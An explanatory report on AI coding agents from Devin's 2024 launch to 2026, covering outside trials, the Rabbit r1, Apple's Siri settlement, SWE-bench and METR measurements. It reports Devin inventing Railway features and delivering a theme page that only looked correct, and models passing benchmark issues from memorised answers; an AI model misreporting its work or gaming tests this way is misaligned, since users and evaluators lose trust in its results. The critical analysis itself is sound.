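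The footage is weak evidence for that last claim. Cognition never gave Devin the request for instructions, so the footage doesn't show whether Devin could have written good ones. 80 Level also blames the company, calling the omission a significant error.

Brown also found that the errors Devin fixes in the video were its own. They were in several files that Brown looked for in the client's repository and couldn't find, because Devin had written them itself. Some of the errors were of a kind that a human programmer would hardly make. Being able to correct its own code makes an agent more useful, but a viewer would naturally assume that Devin was repairing the client's code. The benchmark was better evidence that Devin could repair code it hadn't written, since it had made working changes to other people's code there 79 times.

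Much of the work was also unnecessary. The repository came with a README, a file of instructions, and Brown found that its commands still worked after he changed one line. He said that to get the same results as Devin, he had to set up a suitable cloud computer and "run literally two commands with the right paths". Devin wrote new code instead. Brown thought some of it was bad, such as a hand-written loop for reading a file where Python has a standard way to do it. At one point Devin ran a command that takes the first five lines of a file and then the last five of those five. The long plan with its ticked boxes therefore made the job look harder than it was.

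According to 80 Level, the client was Felipe, who runs the YouTube channel Computer Vision Engineer and posted his own video about Devin's mistakes. He said he had been unable to get the required versions of different programs to work together. If so, much of what he wanted help with was the setup that Brown mentions before his two commands. That would make the job harder than "two commands" suggests, but it would also make the missing instructions a more serious fault.

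The video gives an impression of quick work, but the timestamps in Devin's chat window suggest that it took hours. prog.world's *Devin AI* reads the first as 15:24 and the last as 21:41. V0ldek, a forum user who summarised an article by the AI researcher Devansh, also puts the time at more than six hours, but according to one summary of Brown's video, the chat ran into the next day. The timestamps also include any time that Devin spent waiting for a person to reply. Brown needed about half an hour. He had the advantage of having watched the video first, but six hours is still about twelve times as long.

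Brown and others also noticed the words "road damage" in the Upwork search box, which suggests that Cognition had looked for a job of this kind. Choosing a suitable example is normal in advertising, as 80 Level and prog.world both accept. The choice matters here because Wu had written about "jobs" in the plural, but Cognition showed only one and didn't say how many others it had tried.

Some of the other criticism was poor. prog.world repeated complaints that Cognition's website looked amateurish and that Devin had not built it, which is little evidence of what Devin could do. It also claimed that almost every Cognition video had exactly the same errors, but its examples came from the Upwork video. V0ldek mocked a second demo in which Devin spent an hour writing tests for some modular arithmetic. The task was probably as easy as V0ldek thought, but that doesn't show the demo was faked.

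### The false line and the footage

Brown's accusation of lying was narrower than the headlines about it. Santo (2024), who presents the Changelog News podcast, quotes Brown as saying he made the video because Cognition "lied about what Devin could do in the video description", many people repeated the lie without checking it, and people outside the industry came to believe that AI might soon replace programmers. Brown said Devin's actual performance was unsurprising for the time and that he would not have bothered with Devin if not for these reasons.

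The line in question told viewers they would see Devin earn money. Tangermann, in *The “First AI Software Engineer” Is Bungling the Vast Majority of Tasks*, quotes Cognition's claim that Devin could "make money taking on messy tasks", and Brown's version is that viewers could watch Devin "get paid for doing work". The footage doesn't show a client hiring Devin, accepting its report or paying for it. Since the client had asked for something else, there is little reason to think he would have paid.

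Devin's work on screen appears to be real. It got a model from an old repository to run and produced results, which Brown called "kind of impressive". Gun.io quotes him as wishing that the company "had been truthful and took the win". Wu's caption in the launch post also accurately described Devin writing and debugging code to run a computer vision model, then sampling the data and compiling a report. With that caption alone, the video would have been a fair, if flattering, demonstration, but the claim that it showed a completed Upwork job made it a staged demo.

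In an online discussion of Brown's analysis, one programmer defended the engineers, arguing that the video itself contained no lies and that somebody in marketing had probably written the description without asking them. That may be true of the description, but the chief executive himself wrote in the launch announcement that Devin could do real Upwork jobs. Orosz also quotes the company as saying that Devin "has even completed real jobs on Upwork". Cognition may have had other jobs in mind, but it published no evidence that a client had accepted any of them.

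Cognition seems never to have answered Brown in public. Its blog lists no posts between the SWE-bench report of 15 March and a product update on 5 June, which describes improvements to Devin. In a May 2026 interview relayed by Hong, a reporter for the Korean outlet DigitalToday, Wu addressed the fear that Devin would take programmers' jobs, saying that Cognition had "never thought of this as replacing humans". In the launch post, Cognition called Devin a teammate and said that engineers would be free for more interesting problems, which partly supports him. But it also called Devin a software engineer and offered it for hire under the heading "Hire Devin".

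### Could a slow agent still be useful?

Some people in the same discussion thought Devin's critics were judging it by the wrong standard. One objected that the critics relied on a promotional video and ignored favourable reports from people who had used Devin. Others replied that they couldn't check those reports without access to the product.

One commenter offered a stronger defence, arguing that Devin did not need to be nearly as fast as a human engineer. Even if it took a day to do a job that takes a person an hour, it would cost a fraction of the engineer's pay. This is reasonable, and it makes the six hours in the Upwork video less damning. A programmer can leave an agent running overnight or run several at once, so its speed matters little as long as nobody is waiting for the result.

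Commenters replied that someone has to check the work. One wrote that if an engineer spends 20 minutes or more reading bad code to understand what the agent did, the agent has failed even if it completed the task. Another added that an agent used a thousand times would fill a project with code that nobody could maintain.

Which side is right depends on how often the agent succeeds and how much human time it requires. Suppose a job takes a person h minutes, briefing the agent and checking its work takes r minutes, and the agent succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the person does the whole job. The expected human time with the agent is r + (1 − p)h, which is less than h only when r is less than p × h. The agent's speed does not affect this result. At Devin's SWE-bench rate of 13.86 percent, using the agent for an hour-long job would save time only if briefing and checking took less than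 about eight minutes. At a success rate of 80 percent, the limit would be 48 minutes.

On these assumptions, Devin's main weakness in spring 2024 was how often it failed, and its slowness mattered much less. The SWE-bench rate may not apply to other work, but *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025) reports that when the research lab Answer.AI later gave Devin 20 of the lab's own tasks, it succeeded at only three.

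## April 2024 to early 2025: the first outside trials of Devin, and other agent demos

On 10 December 2024, nine months after the launch, Cognition put Devin on general sale. For $500 a month, an engineering team got unlimited users and could give Devin work through the chat program Slack, according to AlternativeTo's *Devin is now generally available for engineering teams at $500/month* (2024). Cognition recommended small jobs, such as minor interface bugs and first drafts of changes from a team's backlog, which were far more modest than the "thousands of decisions" in the launch post. It advised users to define each task clearly, explain how to test the result and keep sessions under about three hours.

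Outsiders could now choose Devin's tasks and report its failures. Two detailed counts of its results appeared within weeks, and in both Devin failed most of the time.

### Answer.AI's month with Devin

Answer.AI tested Devin on 20 tasks over a month and published a note on each. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* lists three successes, 14 failures and three inconclusive results.

Devin succeeded at the first task, in which a member of staff asked it to copy data from Notion, a note-taking program, into a Google spreadsheet. It read the technical documentation for both services, told the user which menus to click to get the necessary login credentials, and wrote a script that filled in the spreadsheet. This took about an hour, but only a few minutes of the user's time. Devin also built a program that Johno Whitaker needed to debunk some claims about the past positions of Jupiter and Saturn.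 He described the program in Slack messages from his phone.

The failures could take up much more of a person's time. One employee asked for a feature that would compare what a user typed with values in a database and show a warning if they conflicted. After several hours of working through Devin's attempts, the employee gave up and wrote the feature alone in about 90 minutes. Another asked for a minimal example of a custom colour theme for a web page. Devin supplied a page that looked right and would have been convincing in a recorded demo, but when the employee tried to change the theme, nothing happened. The colours came from the default theme, and Devin's custom theme had no effect.

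The best-known case involved Railway, a service for putting applications online. An Answer.AI employee asked Devin to put several applications into a single deployment so that they could share a database. Railway does not support such a deployment, but Devin spent more than a day on it and made up Railway features. Answer.AI recorded the result as inconclusive because the request was faulty. Still, a competent colleague would have pointed out the problem, and Devin's failure to do so wasted more time than an ordinary bug would have.

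| Kind of task | Tasks | Successes | Inconclusive | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating a new project | 8 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Research | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Analysing existing code | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Changing existing code | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Answer.AI had expected new projects to be Devin's "sweet spot", partly because of the misleading Upwork video.

### Why the failures were hard to avoid

The team's main complaint was that nobody could predict which tasks Devin would complete. Jobs that resembled the early successes failed in unexpected ways. If the staff had known beforehand which three tasks would succeed, they could have given Devin only those, and the 15 percent success rate would hardly have mattered. Instead they had to try everything, and they found the hours spent trying to rescue bad attempts more frustrating than the failures themselves. Whitaker concluded that the tasks Devin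 could handle were so small and well defined that he might as well do them himself, while the larger ones that might save him time would probably fail.

The table covers too few tasks to show whether Devin was worse with existing code. Devin succeeded at none of the nine tasks on existing code, but if its three successes had fallen at random among the 20 tasks, all three would have been among the other 11 about one time in seven.

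They are also too small to estimate the overall success rate precisely. The simple formula that works for Devin's 570 benchmark issues gives a lower limit below zero for 20 tasks. Wilson's method, which suits small samples better, gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 36 percent for Answer.AI's result. That interval contains Devin's SWE-bench score, so the trial does not contradict the benchmark.

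The interval also doesn't account for Answer.AI's unusual choice of software. At least six of the 14 failures involved nbdev, a system for writing programs in notebooks, or FastHTML, a toolkit for building websites. A language model has probably seen far less code written with these than with the popular projects in SWE-bench. Hamel Husain, one of the testers, said that Devin struggled with the lab's internal tools despite having plenty of documentation and examples. He had not had this problem with Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, where he could correct the AI in small steps. A company with more conventional software might have had more success with Devin, but the comparison with Cursor suggests that letting the agent work unsupervised was part of the problem.

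### An engineer who kept the subscription

Liquid AI, which develops AI models, subscribed to Devin on the first day of general sale. One of its engineers gave Devin ten tasks on the company's chat application. *Testing Devin* (tuliren, 2024), published on Christmas Day, reported that Devin completed one task, partly completed another and failed eight. The trial cost $212.

Devin fully succeeded only at the simplest of the ten tasks, writing a stand-in for a database connection so that programmers could run tests without a real database. It also wrote an acceptable draft of a new connection to a language model, but the engineer then thought of a better design, found it too much trouble to explain and finished the job alone. In the other eight, Devin produced no working change or did not solve the problem, even after several rounds of corrections. The engineer judged Devin "way worse than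 me + Claude", but expected it to be much better within six months.

Liquid AI kept its subscription anyway. By April 2025 the engineer expected Devin to complete 30 to 50 percent of a job and planned to finish the rest by hand. *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (tuliren, 2025) describes Devin's main advantage as working on its own computer. The engineer could start two or three copies on different approaches to the same feature, compare the results and develop the best one. One person could use about five copies at most, because someone still had to finish the work. Devin still failed at some routine jobs, such as upgrading a common code-checking tool, but the engineer considered $500 a month a good investment and had also bought a subscription for personal projects.

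A score that counts only finished jobs doesn't measure this kind of value. Suppose a job takes a person an hour and Devin reliably does 40 percent of it. The person needs 36 minutes for the rest, so Devin saves time if briefing it and checking its work take less than 24 minutes. If Devin instead completes 15 percent of such jobs and leaves nothing usable from the others, briefing and checking must average less than nine minutes per job. The 30 to 50 percent figure is one engineer's impression, though, and nobody timed the work.

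The engineer attributed the change to learning how to use Devin, for example by splitting a large function into smaller ones that Devin could test separately. Cognition may also have improved the product in those four months. VentureBeat reported that the company released Devin 2.0 that April and cut the minimum price from about $500 to $20 a month, plus usage charges.

A Stanford researcher had made a more general argument for working this way soon after Answer.AI published its results. *Hands-on Experience with Devin* reports that the best score on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, rose from 0.33 percent in October 2023 to 55 percent at the start of 2025, while people who used agents for their own work were often disappointed. The 55 percent was the best result of any system, so it does not show how good Devin was. The researcher had used Devin for a month and attributed its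 failures to problems such as poor communication, poor planning and ignorance of what the surrounding software allows. The Railway job is a clear example of the last problem.

On this view, benchmarks reward an agent for finishing alone, but users often change their minds, know things the agent doesn't, or want to keep control. The researcher's group had built agents that consult the user as they work. People who tried them preferred the results to those of fully autonomous agents in 86 percent of comparisons for travel planning, 74 percent for analysing tables and 66 percent for surveying related research. None of these was a programming task, and the researcher had a stake in the approach. But the argument fits what happened at both companies, where people got more from AI when they could correct it as it worked. Even after a month of problems with Devin, the researcher called it a "solid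 step" and had found no other outside agent worth using for more than one session.

### The Rabbit r1

Devin at least did some of what Cognition advertised. Two months before Devin launched, another start-up promised an agent that would use everyday apps, but the product it went on to sell could hardly use them.

At the CES trade show in January 2024, Rabbit's founder, Jesse Lyu, introduced the r1, a $199 orange gadget about half the size of an iPhone. Users would hold down a button and say what they wanted. According to Cult of Mac's *Ask AI-powered Rabbit R1 for anything (without touching an app)* (2024), the keynote presented it as able to call an Uber, order a meal or book a fairly complex holiday. Lyu said the r1 could do this because of a "large action model", which Michigan Public (2024) described as a system that learns how people use websites and apps and then imitates them. Rabbit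 sold 10,000 units on the first day.

The device that reached customers in the spring connected to only four services: Uber, the food-delivery company DoorDash, Spotify and the image generator Midjourney. Pierce reported in his Verge article *Rabbit R1 review* that it had got him "zero rides and zero meals". When he asked it for his weekly Spotify playlist, he got a song with a similar name. At CES, Lyu had blamed the Wi-Fi when the r1 could not do most of what he had just described on stage. After testing the finished product, Pierce suspected that the Wi-Fi had been working.

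Gizmodo's *Rabbit R1 Review* reports slightly more success. DoorDash worked, and Uber worked on the second attempt, after the r1 got both the pick-up point and the destination wrong on the first. *You'll probably need to learn a new acronym* (Lazzaro, 2024) mentions users who received the wrong meal or had it sent to the wrong address. The r1 could sometimes operate apps, but it was too unreliable to be trusted to spend money unsupervised.

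It is harder to tell whether the R1 contained the promised AI model. Android Authority's *The Rabbit R1 might be (somehow) sketchier than first thought* (2024) reported that three software developers got into Rabbit's servers in May 2024, and that one of them said the company used a "hardcoded list of locations" to decide where to click. Such a program follows a script written for each app, so it could not learn a new app by watching. Rabbit's *on Playwright* replied that outsiders could reach only the machines that carry out the clicks, and that the LAM ran elsewhere and sent them commands. If so, the developers could not have found it there. But the company also wrote that most consumer apps are regular enough for fixed rules to handle much of the work, which is close to what its critics had described.

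More importantly, Rabbit later conceded in *LAM playground*, its page for a redesigned agent, that the first version handled "a specific set of services" and that technical limitations made it hard to add more. The keynote had presented a system that could learn to use apps in general. Fortune (2024) reported that by November 2024 Rabbit had released more than 20 updates and a second-generation LAM meant to work on any website.

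Many buyers had stopped using the r1 by then. That September, Davis reported in *Only 5,000 people are using the Rabbit R1 at any given time* that, according to Lyu, about 5,000 of 100,000 buyers were using it at any given moment and Rabbit had needed to launch before the device was ready. Lyu later put returns at below 5 percent, according to TechRadar's *rabbit returns*, though people may not bother to return a $199 gadget that disappoints them. The r1 was still on sale in February 2026, when Lyu said in Sherry's *This Founder Seeks Redemption by Creating a ‘Cyberdeck’ for Vibe Coding* (2026) that he and his company were on a "redemption arc".

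### Apple's delayed Siri

Apple made a similar promise to far more people. At its developer conference in June 2024, it previewed a version of Siri, its voice assistant, that would understand the user's situation and carry out actions inside apps, according to AppleInsider. It then advertised the new Siri with the iPhone 16, which went on sale that September. PhoneArena's *This is how much eligible U.S. iPhone users might receive* describes one advertisement, "More Personal Siri", which starred the actor Bella Ramsey as a guest at a business event.

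The phones shipped without these features. In March 2025 Apple postponed them and withdrew the advertisements, which had run for several months, according to MacRumors' *Apple to Pay $250 Million to Settle Class Action* (2026). iPhone owners could not try the agent at all, whereas r1 buyers could try theirs and see that it failed.

On 19 March 2025 an iPhone buyer, Peter Landsheft, sued Apple in a federal court in California for false advertising, among other claims. Seven similar cases were combined with his. The buyers argued that Apple's marketing had led them to overpay for their phones. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* of 5 May 2026 commits Apple to pay $250 million. It covers people in the United States who bought an iPhone 16 model, iPhone 15 Pro or 15 Pro Max between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025.

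The evidence shows that Apple advertised an agent it could not deliver on time, but it is not enough to call the preview a staged demo. Apple denies wrongdoing, and the case was settled before a trial. According to the agreement, the lawyers' investigation confirmed the "existence, development, and marketing" of the features, so Apple had apparently built something, but the agreement does not indicate how well the software worked in June 2024.

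The court gave the settlement preliminary approval in July 2026 and will hold a final hearing on 24 February 2027. Lake (2026), in *What is the Apple Siri settlement?*, reports a standard payment of $25 per phone, which could rise to $95 if few people file claims by 21 December. The buyers' experts estimated that each buyer had overpaid by $61.06. Apple said it had settled claims about "the availability of two additional features" to concentrate on its products. According to IBTimes UK, Apple still faces a separate suit in which South Korea's National Pension Service alleges that misleading claims about AI caused losses to shareholders.

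Apple released the new Siri as a beta on 14 September 2026, 27 months after the preview. Its features include the use of personal information, awareness of what is on the screen and actions in apps, according to iClarified's *Apple Launches Siri AI Beta With Personal Context, Onscreen Awareness* (2026). The technology writer David Pogue tried 125 requests on it that week, and Christoffel (2026) presented the result as a list, *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*. Google took only about a year to release the kind of live conversation shown in its Gemini video.

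### What it was reasonable to believe in January 2025

In January 2025 Apple had not yet announced the delay to its Siri upgrade, and the engineer at Liquid AI had published only the disappointing results. An observer could see two independent trials in which Devin had fully completed four of 30 tasks, a gadget that had failed for most of its reviewers, and a Siri upgrade that was missing from phones Apple had been selling for four months.

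This was good evidence that an agent working alone on a real job would usually fail, and that a user would often discover the failure only after spending time on it. It also justified giving little weight to any company's demo of an agent working across apps until outsiders had tried the product. A person who refused to hand over a project to Devin that month would have been right.

The evidence against AI as a programming aid was much weaker. Answer.AI's staff went back to Cursor, and the engineer at Liquid AI went back to working with Claude. These testers already used AI for programming every day, but they doubted whether it could yet work without them.

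The trials were also of little use for predicting the following year. Tangermann, reporting Answer.AI's result, left open whether an AI assistant would ever be able to replace a software engineer competently. Twenty tasks with one product could not settle that, and the best information about the speed of change suggested that agents were improving quickly. The top score on SWE-bench Lite had risen from almost nothing to more than half in 15 months. These gains had not yet made Devin dependable, so nobody could assume they would carry over to real work, but anyone forecasting that agents would remain as unreliable as Devin needed a reason to think the improvement would stop.

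## 2025: how coding agents improved

In late 2024 the best coding agent resolved just over half of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. A year later the best one resolved about four in five, and agents could finish much longer programming tasks. However, a randomized trial found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down in early 2025, and OpenAI later found that SWE-bench Verified had faulty tests and leaked answers. Agents still improved a great deal, but their scores are a poor guide to how useful they were.

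### SWE-bench Verified from release to release

| Date | System | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Amazon Q Developer Agent | 55.0% |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o3, announced but not yet released | 71.7% |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.5% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 74.9% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% |

Epoch AI uses the first two scores and the last one in a review of progress during 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, gives Opus 4.1's 74.5 percent as the best score around the middle of the year.

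The rise is 26 points when measured from Amazon's agent but only nine when measured from o3, and the best score rose by just three points between December 2024 and August 2025. However, the public could not use o3 until April 2025. A commenter replying to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, put the best score that April at about 64 percent, which makes sense if the commenter counted only released models. Programmers therefore saw most of the improvement during 2025, although OpenAI had achieved much of it by the end of 2024.

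Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets at each issue. Anthropic's scores in the table count one attempt. In May 2025 the company also reported 80.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, 7.5 points above the model's score in the table. For the higher figure, the model wrote several edits for each issue. Anthropic discarded those that broke the project's existing tests, used another model to pick the best of the rest, and ran the hidden tests only on that edit. The method is legitimate, and a customer could copy it, but it uses several times as much computing. Comparing this 80.2 percent with the 80.9 percent for Opus 4.5 would wrongly suggest that agents barely improved between May and November.

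### Training, tools and the command line

Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. For programming, a company gives the model a task, lets it write and run code, and tests the result automatically. If the tests pass, training makes the steps the model took more likely next time. The company can repeat this over a huge number of tasks without paying people to grade the answers.

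This works best when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on another programming test where models had no external tools, though it had too little earlier data to be sure. The method is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction, where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

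Training also made models better at using tools. In 2024 Princeton's SWE-agent gained more than ten points from commands that its developers had designed for a language model. In 2025 Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4 with only a command line and a simple file editor. Scaffolds still mattered, and Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that it significantly upgraded its own in February 2026.

Agents also became easier to supervise. Anthropic previewed Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI followed with a command-line version of Codex in April. Programmers start these agents in a terminal window, inside the project they are working on, and can watch the work and interrupt if it goes wrong. Devin's early customers had complained that they lost hours to an agent working out of sight on its own computer, and some had gone back to tools they could correct in small steps. Command-line agents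 combined that control with Devin's ability to run code and fix its own mistakes.

### A benchmark of real Upwork jobs

Cognition claimed in 2024 that Devin could do real jobs on Upwork, but it never published a success rate. In February 2025 OpenAI released SWE-Lancer, a benchmark that tests the same ability. According to *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025), it contains more than 1,400 real software jobs from Upwork that paid a total of $1 million, or about $700 per job.

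Because each job has its actual price, the benchmark can report a model's result as money earned as well as the share of jobs completed. The two can differ a lot. A model that completed nine $100 jobs and failed one $9,100 job would complete 90 percent of the jobs but earn only 9 percent of the money.

The best models could not complete most of the jobs, so a claim that AI could do freelance programming in general would still have been false nearly a year after Devin's launch. The result is more informative than Cognition's video because the models had to attempt jobs they might fail. It does not cover some of a freelancer's work, such as finding clients and keeping them satisfied.

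*Can AI Freelancers Compete?* also introduces its own benchmark of more than 1,100 freelance-style tasks that a computer can grade. Its prices are estimates, and the reported average of about $306 is inconsistent with the reported total of roughly $1.6 million, since 1,100 tasks at $306 each would be worth only about $340,000. SWE-Lancer's real prices are much better evidence of what the work was worth.

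### Time horizons

SWE-bench Verified could not show how far agents had progressed beyond small bug fixes. METR developed a measure that could, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes in half of its attempts. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in a few minutes, and the figure does not mean that the model can work alone for two hours.

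Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure in March 2025. They first timed people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR now runs each agent six times on every task and checks suspicious runs for cheating, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It then fits a curve to the results, which has the form

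p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time that a person needs, h is the time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. tdo's thread also reports that it succeeded 80 percent of the time on 25-minute tasks. These figures imply a β of about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5's success rate would fall from 86 percent on 15-minute tasks to about 25 percent on eight-hour tasks, with no sharp drop at two hours. Its results also varied among tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

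The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. OpenAI's o3 then reached 1 hour 32 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4 reached 1 hour 50 minutes shortly before GPT-5. In August, ryan_greenblatt (2025) calculated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the horizon had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. He saw faster progress than before but no very large jumps. By December, METR had measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 50 minutes. METR's David Rein explains this figure in a podcast interview, AXRP's *47* (2026).

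The individual figures are much less certain than they look. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.5 had an upper limit 4.4 times as high as the estimate. METR (2026) then expanded its set to 228 tasks, which reduced the ratio to 2.3. Only 31 of these tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. METR (2026) later calculated that correcting errors in the human times might cut the best models' horizons by about 30 percent, although the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60 percent.

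The rate of growth is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. The horizons could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were consistently too long or too short, but this would not change the trend because it would affect old and new models about equally. The trend could still change if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, because those tasks would then look shorter than they really were. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

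By early 2026, agents were becoming too capable for METR's tasks to measure reliably. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR began warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable, then added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in November. According to Newsroom America, it found that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

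Most of METR's tasks are tidier than ordinary work. METR writes them to be self-contained and times people who are new to the project, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new hire could do in two hours than to what a long-serving employee could. Agents score lower when people grade the whole result than when automatic tests grade their work. In the November update, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

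Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between METR's horizons and agents' performance on real work is enormous. He compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with OpenAI and Google data on agents doing real work for the companies' employees. He used the length of task at which an agent succeeds 80 percent of the time. For the best models of September 2026, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, 133 times the roughly 12 minutes in OpenAI's data. This comparison exaggerates the difference because OpenAI's staff were not necessarily using the best models. When Naam matched the models, the ratio was 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. These ratios still depend on an extrapolation, but even a much smaller ratio would mean that METR's horizons do not measure the length of job an employer can hand to an agent.

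### Faulty tests and leaked answers

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, after it audited 138 difficult issues and found faults in 59.4 percent of them. In one issue, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, but the description never mentions that name. An agent could fix the problem correctly and still fail because it had chosen another name. Another issue came from a change that fixed three separate bugs, and the tests check all three even though the description covers only one.

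The faults affect about 82 issues, or 16 percent of the benchmark. If an agent could pass none of these without having seen the answers, the highest legitimate score would be about 84 percent, and Opus 4.5 was already close to that. Epoch AI had earlier cited analyses that put the error rate at only 5 to 10 percent, and found that at least one of the models it had tested had solved 87 percent of the issues. Both findings suggest a higher limit, but some models may have passed faulty issues because they had seen the answers.

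OpenAI found evidence of this in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 issues that the company considered almost impossible. One issue required a setting called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this setting in about version 4.1. OpenAI also got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a fix for another issue word for word, including a programmer's comment.

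The 31 issues make up 6.2 percent of the benchmark. If Opus 4.5 passed a similar number from memory, its score without them would be about 75 percent, so leaked answers could account for the whole rise from 74.9 to 80.9 percent. This estimate is rough because OpenAI did not publish such a count for Opus, and memory could also have helped with issues that had fair tests. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful gains in real programming.

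The earlier rise, from 55 percent to about 75 percent, is more reliable evidence that agents improved. Faulty tests that reject good fixes lower both old and new scores, so they can't explain an increase. Leaked answers can explain part of the increase if newer models have memorized more of them, but the older models had probably been trained on many of the same public projects.

Other tests also support the view that coding agents really improved. METR keeps some of its tasks private, and the longest time horizon on its tasks more than doubled between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, when SWE-bench Verified was least informative. On SWE-bench Pro, which uses longer and more realistic tasks, scores rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for Verified because it found fewer leaked answers in Pro.

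OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken and withdraws the company's recommendation of the benchmark. An agent that scores 80 percent must therefore be passing some of the broken tasks, which is possible because some tests are too weak and accept incomplete fixes. But most of the 57-point rise must have another cause, since the tasks were just as broken when the best score was 23 percent. The benchmarks are good evidence that agents improved a lot in 2025, but they don't reliably measure how much work agents could do by the end of the year.

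### The developers who slowed down

METR's first trial raised a different doubt, about whether a capable agent saves its user time. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and it had more than a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

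METR's trial ran from February to June 2025 and covered 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. For each task, the developer first estimated how long it would take with and without AI, and METR then decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Developers who were allowed AI could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, but tasks with AI took 19 percent longer, after adjusting for those tasks being slightly harder by chance. Afterwards the developers still believed AI had made them 20 percent faster. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39 percent reduction and machine-learning researchers 38 percent. The developers predicted quite well which tasks would be long and which short, and were wrong mainly about the effect of AI.

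The researchers watched screen recordings and found that, with AI, the developers spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its output. The developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they did accept. The slowdown was greater on work they knew well, and the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge they had built up over years. The researchers considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, but the trial was too small to establish how much each contributed.

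Inexperience with the tools does not seem to explain the slowdown. Only 44 percent of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had slowed down by a similar amount, and the researchers saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. More practice might still have helped.

The trial shows that a good benchmark score did not guarantee any benefit to an expert. Public models could resolve roughly 64 percent of the issues in SWE-bench Verified that spring, yet the best tools still slowed these developers down. The trial cannot show how much agents improved later in the year, because it compared work with and without AI, not older AI with newer AI. The researchers also had early evidence that an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution for these projects but left out documentation or important tests. A benchmark might accept such an edit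 even though a developer would still have to finish it.

METR's second trial suggests that the effect had changed by late 2025. The returning developers were an estimated 18 percent faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent faster to 9 percent slower. This slightly overlaps the interval from the first trial, so the two results alone do not prove a change. The new recruits were an estimated 4 percent faster, with an interval from 15 percent faster to 9 percent slower. Besides holding back tasks, some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

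METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which may have put off developers who did not want to give up AI. Other developers ran several agents at once or did something else while an agent worked, so METR could not measure exactly how long each task took. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* estimates a speedup of about 20 percent after adjusting for the missing tasks and developers. Its author deliberately chose assumptions that favour AI and does not present the figure as a best guess. METR itself believes AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026 than a year earlier.

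### Paying customers

Programmers adopted agents quickly despite the first trial. According to a company statement that AI Futures Project quotes, by the start of September 2025 Claude Code was earning revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year, or about $42 million a month, and its usage had grown more than tenfold in three months. METR reported that by February 2026 Claude Code was writing about 4 percent of all commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub.

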